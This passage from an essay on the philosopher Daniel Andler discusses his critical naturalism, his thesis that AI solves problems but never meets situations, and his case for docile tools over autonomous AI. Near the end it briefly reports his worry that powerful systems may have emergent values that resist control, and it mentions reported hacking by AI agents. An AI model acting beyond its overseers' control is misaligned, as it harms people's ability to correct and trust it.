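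His discussion of evolution concentrates on the programme that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby developed at Santa Barbara, in which the mind is a collection of modules that natural selection shaped to deal with problems our ancestors faced. Their best-known evidence involves a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A alone or A and 4. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult and the cards describe four customers in a bar; they then check the beer drinker and the child. Cosmides took this as a sign of an evolved capacity for detecting cheats. Andler's CREA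 colleague Dan Sperber, with two others, argued in 1995 that people solve the puzzle whenever the context makes the right cards seem relevant, whether or not cheating is involved.

Andler defends the Santa Barbara programme as a source of good hypotheses, despite objections to its view of evolution, its neglect of the brain and its reliance on modules. He then turns to social life and presents culture as itself evolving naturally, in interaction with genes.

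Cova noticed that in these chapters Andler usually criticises the leading approach in a field for dividing the mind into parts that researchers can study separately, and then puts his hopes in less orthodox work. Cova agrees that nothing yet guarantees that the mind divides up in this way. He also observes that Andler has more to say about general frameworks than about particular findings. This makes sense if the question is whether science could ever cover the whole of human life, but less if it is whether the research is fruitful. Andler says without qualification that it is, and readers have to take some of this on trust.

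### The limit and the critical attitude

He has reservations about how far the results reach. He describes the picture of human beings that has emerged as fragmentary, full of gaps and often controversial, and he thinks most of the explanations are only partly naturalistic. One central capacity, behaving appropriately in most real-life circumstances, seems to him entirely out of reach. This is what he meant by intelligence in the 2000 paper. Researchers can study the guests' hearing, memory and reading of faces, but these abilities do not determine what behaviour is appropriate that evening, and he considers appropriateness normative in a strong sense.

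Andler calls the resulting position critical naturalism. He had used the term before, and also spoke of "minimal" naturalism. A critical naturalist encourages research of this kind and welcomes what comes of it, but is critical in three ways:

- She examines the assumptions, methods and results of cognitive science, and above all its large promises, because the field is young and has a great influence on how people see themselves and run their institutions.
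- She trusts scientists more than anyone else on limited questions that they can handle, but does not give them the last word on what the answers amount to.
- She rejects the conclusion, common among radical naturalists, that science has exposed our picture of ourselves as an illusion.

Andler argues that this sort of debunking betrays naturalism, whose point was to discard preconceptions of every kind, including scientific ones. He thinks that much traditional philosophy and social science survives, and that its practitioners can work with cognitive scientists more closely than either side expects.

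Cova objects that Andler has misdescribed the two camps. If everything is natural, every science is trivially a science of nature, but need not resemble physics, chemistry or biology as they are now. Andler portrays naturalists as wanting the natural sciences to absorb the social ones, and their opponents as wanting the two to coexist. Cova thinks it is more often the other way round. When some researchers proposed connecting sociology with cognitive science, without reducing one to the other, sociologists attacked them in the name of their discipline's independence. In debates on autism, naturalists often want to combine several levels of analysis, while their opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, are reluctant to revise their theories in light of the natural sciences.

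Two examples do not show what naturalists in general believe, and Andler's complaint fits the radicals well enough. Some years before the book, he argued in a paper on the social sciences (Andler 2010) that both camps have too narrow an idea of science. But if Cova is right about ordinary naturalists, many of them already hold something close to critical naturalism, and Andler's position is less unusual than he makes it sound.

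### Can science explain appropriate behaviour?

The limit's distinctive features all depend on the step from claiming that appropriateness is normative to claiming that it resists naturalistic explanation. Andler has not always made the second claim equally strongly. In 2000 he called contextual norms irreducible. In his summary of the book he says only that appropriateness is "seemingly resistant" to a naturalistic account, and P. F. reports that the agent's intelligence escapes the methods of naturalism for the time being. The claim that naturalism cannot yet explain appropriateness is much easier to defend than the claim that it never can, but it is also a much weaker objection to naturalism. Engel (2000) also asked where norms come in, but about meaning and thought, in *Wherein Lies the Normative Dimension in Meaning and Mental Content?*, the paper printed directly after Andler's.

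A stronger naturalist would start by noting that people are physical creatures and that they behave appropriately most of the time. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI, as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Something in the guests' brains, bodies and upbringing must account for their tact. Norms can also be found in nature. On Ruth Millikan's theory of function, a heart is supposed to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping it. A diseased heart falls short of this standard, although everything in it obeys the laws of physics. Learning can produce standards too. A child who says the wrong thing at table notices the faces around her and does better next time. Neural networks can also become sensitive to context through training. Since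 groups tend to reward tact and punish clumsiness, genetic and cultural evolution could have favoured tact.

Andler had anticipated part of this reply. Explaining the norm by function treats appropriate behaviour as the correct working of a mechanism, the option he rejected in 2000. A good reason to reject it as an account of the norm is that natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, and training favours whatever the trainers approve of, and neither has to be appropriate. Suppose the host insults an absent friend and one guest objects. The guest may lose everyone's approval and be no more likely to have descendants, and still have done the right thing. Anyone who thinks so is applying a standard that does not come from the theories of function, learning and evolution.

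But a scientist can study how people manage to behave appropriately without supplying the standard they are judged by. Psychologists can explain how children learn to add without deriving arithmetic from facts about the brain. Arithmetic does have agreed answers, as does the card puzzle, where the experimenter can use logic to identify mistaken choices. The dinner has none, so the researcher would have to ask people which responses they find fitting, and rely on her own judgement and theirs to sort the good ones from the bad. That makes the research harder and its results more open to dispute, but it does not make the capacity inexplicable.

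So the step does not show that the capacity itself is beyond science. Because appropriateness is normative, we cannot work out what someone ought to do from scientific facts alone. This is enough to support Andler's refusal to treat science as the final authority, but not his suggestion that a central human capacity is beyond its reach. To support that suggestion, he would need to show that the research is failing for reasons that will persist.

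Other philosophers would say he concedes too much to science. Liberal naturalists believe in nothing supernatural but deny that the sciences can deal with everything in nature. *The Routledge Handbook of Liberal Naturalism* (2022), which has a chapter by Andler on critical naturalism, lists persons, the norms of reasoning, ethics and art among the matters they place beyond the sciences. From their point of view, it is odd to treat norms as a limit reached at the end of the inquiry, when the inquiry relies on them from the start. Even in the card puzzle, the experimenter has to bring a standard of good reasoning to the experiment before she can say that anyone has made a mistake. Andler can grant this and still point out that reflection on good reasoning would never have told us that people who fail the puzzle with letters and numbers succeed when it is about beer.

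António Zilhão, a philosopher in Lisbon, raised a related doubt about an earlier version of Andler's position. In *What does it mean to be a Naturalist in the Human and Social Sciences?* (2010), he imagined a complete physical description of what happens when a central bank lowers interest rates and investment rises, covering the sounds and images that carry the news, the brain states that amount to decisions, and the millions of messages to banks. He argued that even if someone could write this description, it would not explain why the economy behaves as it does. He concluded that a reduction to natural science need not explain anything, so there is no general reason to attempt one.

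Zilhão also found the position close to contradictory, because Andler was then asking researchers to strengthen the programme of showing that everything is natural while making no commitment about how the inquiry would turn out. Zilhão thought the advice was sensible for someone doing research but did not fit the doctrine. Andler largely removes this difficulty in his 2016 book, because the naturalism he defends there consists of the advice and leaves the doctrine undecided.

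The change makes the position easy to accept, though some people still do not. In *Is social constructivism soluble in critical naturalism?*, Andler (2014) considered the view that scientific facts are in some sense the products of social life. He argued that supporters of this view who deny that there is a world independent of language and human practices have given up naturalism altogether, while those who accept that there is one are left with a liberal form of naturalism.

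## The Académie and the return to artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

The Académie des sciences morales et politiques elected Andler to its philosophy section in December 2016, according to *Biography*, on his website. He had retired from the Sorbonne a little over a year earlier. The academy dates from the end of the eighteenth century and has about fifty members in six sections, according to the Collège de France's *Claudine Tiercelin, new member of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques* (2017). Napoleon abolished it in 1803 and the statesman François Guizot restored it in 1832, according to a speech welcoming a new member (Académie des sciences morales et politiques, 2025). Its members discuss papers, award prizes and report on public questions. They also elect new members by ballot, which can take several rounds. Tiercelin, who joined the philosophy section a year after Andler,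 was elected in the third round.

Each new member takes over a predecessor's seat and by custom writes an account of that person's life and work. Andler's account, which the academy published in 2018, was about Bernard d'Espagnat, a physicist who wrote on what quantum mechanics implies about reality, so Andler almost certainly took over d'Espagnat's seat.

As a member of the Académie, Andler directed TESaCo, short for "Technologies émergentes et sagesse collective" (emerging technologies and collective wisdom), from January 2019 to June 2024. In its first journal issue, he summed up the programme as understanding these technologies, explaining them to others and mastering them. He and S. Ciranna edited a book from the project, and it was in press when he last updated his CV. The book includes a chapter on very powerful AI and autonomous robots by Andler and the robotics researcher Mehdi Khamassi.

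In October 2024 Andler joined the scientific council of OPECST, the office that advises both houses of the French parliament on science and technology. Since January 2025 he has been co-president of an ethics committee that his academy shares with the Académie des sciences. The dates of all these posts come from his CV.

### The two enigmas

Andler told Forestier that he came back to AI at the end of the 2010s, when its results had begun to impress governments. He wrote an unpublished 17-page survey of the field, then a book of more than 400 pages, *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine : la double énigme* (Artificial Intelligence, Human Intelligence: The Double Enigma, 2023). He signed the introduction on 1 August 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book has since come out in Italian, Arabic and Mandarin, and a Greek translation is in preparation. His CV lists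 a revised and enlarged French paperback for September 2026.

Reviews of the book were warm. Half of it is a history of AI from Alan Turing onwards, and *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (Boisseau, 2024) called this history the most complete and illuminating account available in French. *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, a review in Futuribles, a French journal about the future, credited Andler above all with making clear what the debate is about.

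He opens with an anecdote about a pregnant dolphin that signalled to a researcher that the researcher was pregnant too, which she did not know. He calls this an enigma, something that stuns us but still seems solvable. He distinguishes it from a mystery, which we can't imagine explaining, and a problem, which is within our reach. To solve the enigma, we have to explain both what happened and why it looked impossible. The dolphin's echolocation partly explains what happened, and our ideas about what an animal can detect and communicate explain why it looked impossible.

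Andler calls artificial intelligence an enigma because researchers make constant progress but never seem to get closer to their target, an artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence. Boisseau mentions chess, conversation and musical composition. People thought each required intelligence until a machine could do it, and then decided that it did not. Andler calls this the curse of AI. He explains it by arguing that the target is a chimera, because intelligence, unlike pumping blood, is not a function that an engineer could build into a mechanism. It looks like one because people always act intelligently by using particular abilities, such as memory or calculation. Engineers seem able to reproduce each of these abilities, so people expect that reproducing them all will reproduce intelligence.

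The other enigma is human intelligence. People recognise it, compare it and even measure it, yet cannot say clearly what it is. Andler's answer, which he had been working towards since his papers on context, is that intelligence is a norm that applies to behaviour and describes how well a person's actions fit her world. No instrument can measure this fit, but it isn't just a matter of taste, since people can give reasons for their judgements and often come to agree, as they do about a painting or a moral choice. Intelligence is therefore not one of the mental abilities that psychologists can examine one at a time.

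If intelligence does not consist in any ability or set of abilities, no new ability can bring a machine closer to it, so nobody can lift the curse. But this conclusion follows from what Andler means by intelligence, and we cannot infer from it what machines will be unable to do. He needs his distinction between problems and situations to show that.

### Problems and situations

In Boisseau's summary, a problem is put to someone, is unambiguous, and is solved once there is a satisfactory answer. A situation is singular and concrete, and it calls on the particular person living through it to act here and now. A chess position is a problem, while a father about to beat his ten-year-old daughter at chess for the fourth time in a row is in a situation. A chess program can find the winning move for him, but he has to notice that she has gone quiet and decide whether to play that move.

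Most psychologists and AI researchers regard intelligence as the ability to solve problems, a view that Andler had earlier called "panproblémisme". He thinks solving problems is only a secondary part of human intelligence, and that people mostly deal with situations, which they do by picking out the features that matter. Often they then formulate a problem, hoping its solution will show them how to act, and at that point a machine can help.

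In the interview with Forestier, Andler raised the obvious reply from an AI specialist, who could offer to model how to act on the relevant features once someone lists them. Andler answers that the person who lists them has already done the intelligent part. She has turned the situation into a problem, and the machine starts from her result.

This explains why a rule-based program needed so much help, as Hubert Dreyfus had argued. Andler goes further than Dreyfus and argues that it is a category mistake to think anyone could give an AI system a sense of situations. He separates two things that people call common sense. One is a large stock of facts about how objects and people behave, and he sees no objection in principle to giving a machine these facts. The other is the ability to approach a situation in a way that usually lets one cope with it. He thinks no machine can have this ability,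 because a machine is never in a situation. Boisseau reports that Andler treats intelligence as a biological characteristic of animals, each of which has surroundings that matter to it.

If a situation requires a body, researchers could try to build one for an AI. Khamassi and others hope to develop an AI that has a body from the start. Andler expects interesting results, but he told Forestier that an AI's connection to its robot would lack the emotional, vital character of his connection to his own body. He also thought that silicon-based artificial life was probably impossible, but admitted that he had not kept up with the research. Much of his case therefore depends on what living things have that machines lack, which he has discussed much less than problems.

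Andler wrote about the notion of a problem as early as 1987, in a forty-page essay, "Problème : une clé universelle ?" (Problem: a universal key?). It appeared in Stengers's *D'une science à l'autre*, a collection on concepts that move from one science to another and may change their meaning as they do. The title and the theme suggest that he was already asking whether psychologists and AI researchers relied too heavily on the notion, but they do not show that he had yet contrasted situations with problems. He credits Dreyfus with that contrast and says that he himself made it more radical.

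### The drinking water of a country

When Forestier asked what very powerful systems might be used for, Andler imagined giving one a complicated social question, such as what to do about drinking water in an African country, and getting back a complete public policy. He worried that if enough such plans seemed good, rightly or wrongly, people might come to trust the systems blindly and hand over whole areas of government, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. Citizens would then have little left to debate. The example is also a good test of his distinction.

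Suppose the government can afford only one water scheme. Pipes into a town would save 400,000 people a quarter of an hour each per day. Wells in the hills would save 100,000 people the two hours a day they now spend fetching water. The pipes are better if the aim is to serve as many people as possible. The wells are better if the aim is to save as many hours as possible, because they would save 200,000 hours a day against 100,000 for the pipes. A computer can solve either problem, but the map and the census do not determine which problem is the right one. They also do not show whether the government should build anything, since the real trouble may be that a landowner has fenced off the springs.

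In Andler's account, people had turned this situation into a problem before the machine started. Villagers complained, a minister decided that water mattered more than roads that year, and an engineer chose what to count.

Yet a minister who now typed a single sentence about the country's water into a leading AI model might well get back both ways of counting, a question about who controls the springs and a suggestion to talk to the women who carry the water. The model would then have done some of the work that Andler reserves for human beings, in much the way Herbert Simon had thought a machine could make a vague problem definite.

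Andler could reply that the model learned all this from people who had dealt with earlier shortages. He does say that such systems rely on strategies humans have used in the past, and that their success may owe something to luck. But a young engineer also learns from other people's experience. A stronger reply is that the model has nothing at stake, since it will never be thirsty or lose an election. That is a good reason to leave the decision to the people who will live with it, but not a reason to expect a worse plan from the model.

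"AI meets no situations" can mean that machines will be bad at finding out what matters in a case that nobody has simplified for them, a claim that experiments can provide evidence against. It can also mean that nothing matters to a machine, however well it performs. Andler moves between the two readings. Much of his thesis's appeal comes from the first, but his arguments mostly support the second. In April 2025 the magazine *Sciences humaines* published an interview with him under a headline that called lived experience the ultimate frontier between human and machine, which fits the second reading.

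### Docile tools

Andler doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence, a system that outdoes humans at everything that takes intelligence. According to Boisseau, Andler worries much more about "transformative" AI, which would change society profoundly but wouldn't have to be superintelligent. In the interview he complained that people discuss regulation as if they firmly believed superintelligence was possible, or even close. He thought technology companies had commercial reasons to encourage this, and that their leaders might also enjoy the thought of owning something that could destroy the world. In his view, surveillance, autonomous weapons, unemployment and the loss of human skills get less attention than they should.

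Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, shares this view, but he reaches it by treating AI as an economic and social phenomenon, without relying on Andler's theory of intelligence. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview for the newspaper *Libération*, he called superintelligence a term from science fiction. Andler had chaired a session with Jordan at the Institut de France that May.

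Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Andler found the comparison misleading. Anyone can learn how to make an atomic bomb, so governments control the material. The nearest equivalents in AI are computing power and data, but he expected technical progress to cut the amounts needed by several orders of magnitude. He also did not think the danger of AI was beyond doubt, as the danger of the bomb was.

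He is no more impressed by general codes of AI ethics, which he calls pious catalogues. People have to apply principles in situations, and it is hard to foresee what will happen in them. He suggests that most ethical questions about AI belong to the ethics of medicine, education, justice or war, wherever people are using it. The question he puts before all of these is whether to use it at all. His answer is a principle of moderation, modelled on subsidiarity, the rule that a higher authority should do only what a lower one can't. One should use AI only when the benefits greatly outweigh the foreseeable drawbacks, and then choose a system just powerful enough for the job. (In the body of the book, as Boisseau quotes it, the test is milder: the net contribution has only to be positive.)

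Andler's objection to autonomous machines is more distinctive. He points out that researchers are deliberately working to increase autonomy and could choose not to, though people discuss its risks as if it would arrive on its own. In the book he calls the aim incoherent, because human autonomy is a mystery and so nobody knows what it would mean to build it; dangerous, because autonomous systems are by definition hard to control; and useless, because we need tools that are powerful, versatile and docile. He wants engineers to build teams of people and machines whose design keeps the people in the main role, so that they cannot give it up out of habit, laziness or pressure to produce.

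The charge of incoherence does not apply to most of what the laboratories are doing. An agent, in the current sense, is a program that works through a long task by itself, and one can build that without understanding free will. Docility is also harder to achieve than Andler's phrase suggests. He told Forestier that it may be impossible to control a very complex system in advance, because its "values" are close to being emergent properties, which its makers did not choose and cannot fix beforehand. If so, a powerful and versatile tool may not be docile, even if its designers want it to be. His principle of moderation deals with this problem better, because under it people would do without the extra power.

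Andler's *L'éducation avec et sans technologie* (2024) argued for an educational "bilingualism", and he returned to the theme in an article for *The Conversation* on 16 September 2026. *Vers un « bilinguisme de l’IA »*, Tolerance.ca's notice of that article, names him as the author. He thinks pupils should learn to do things both with AI and without it, because he fears that people will lose abilities they stop using. He told Forestier that this loss would also harm AI, because AI draws on what human beings can do.

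### The thesis in 2026

Mathematics has been the most spectacular test of AI's ability to solve problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Fable, another company's model, had shown that the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Terence Tao (July 2026) thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

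None of this contradicts Andler, who says that AI is for solving problems. Human mathematicians had posed both questions decades earlier. The same is true of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave an unreleased model that autumn, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). But looking for a proof also requires seeing what is relevant, because one has to decide which intermediate results to aim for. The machine now poses many of these smaller problems itself, though people still supply the original question, and mathematics has an unusually clear standard for judging the answer.

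Programming is closer to the case of the father at the chessboard. Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. "FrontierCode 2.0" (October 2026), from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, introduced a test that grades agents' work on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. A maintainer may reject code that runs perfectly because it is clumsy, does more than she asked, or ignores the project's conventions. She is judging whether the change is appropriate, by criteria that nobody has fully written down. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the test, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

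That result counts against the claim that machines cannot find out what matters unless a person has listed it, though a score below half leaves plenty of room for human judgement. It does not affect the claim that the agent is in no situation of its own, since someone still assigned the job. The usefulness of such agents counts against Andler's view that autonomy is useless, because an assistant that needs instructions at every step is docile but saves much less work.

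In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. This is roughly what one would expect if Andler were right. A simpler explanation is that developers can train a model on millions of tasks if a computer can mark the answers, but they have no such marker for a good policy or a tactful letter. In that case, better ways of judging open-ended work should narrow the gap, whereas on Andler's account some of it should remain however good the training gets. The present gap doesn't show which explanation is right. An open-ended task also differs from a situation in Andler's sense, because someone has usually set the task.

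Some of the technical remarks in the January 2024 interview are out of date. On Gary Marcus's worry about structure, Andler said that researchers could get round the difficulty only in limited, particular cases. A long proof has this kind of structure, with parts that depend on one another. Andler described chatbot training as predicting missing words, followed by a fairly small amount of correction from human feedback. Developers now also train the leading models extensively on tasks with checkable answers. He also said that many specialists regarded the stock of common-sense facts as an unsolved problem, but that difficulty has since become much smaller in practice.

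His main argument never depended on these points, and he has not given it up. In October 2025 he spoke at the Collège de France on whether artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) was a mirage or an "illusion of continuity". He spoke on the subject again in Abu Dhabi that November and in Athens in March 2026, and his CV lists a chapter with the same title as the Collège de France talk for autumn 2026. His warning about control looks stronger than it did in 2024. In October 2026, *Libération*'s introduction to its interview with Jordan listed hacking by OpenAI's agents first among recent events in AI.
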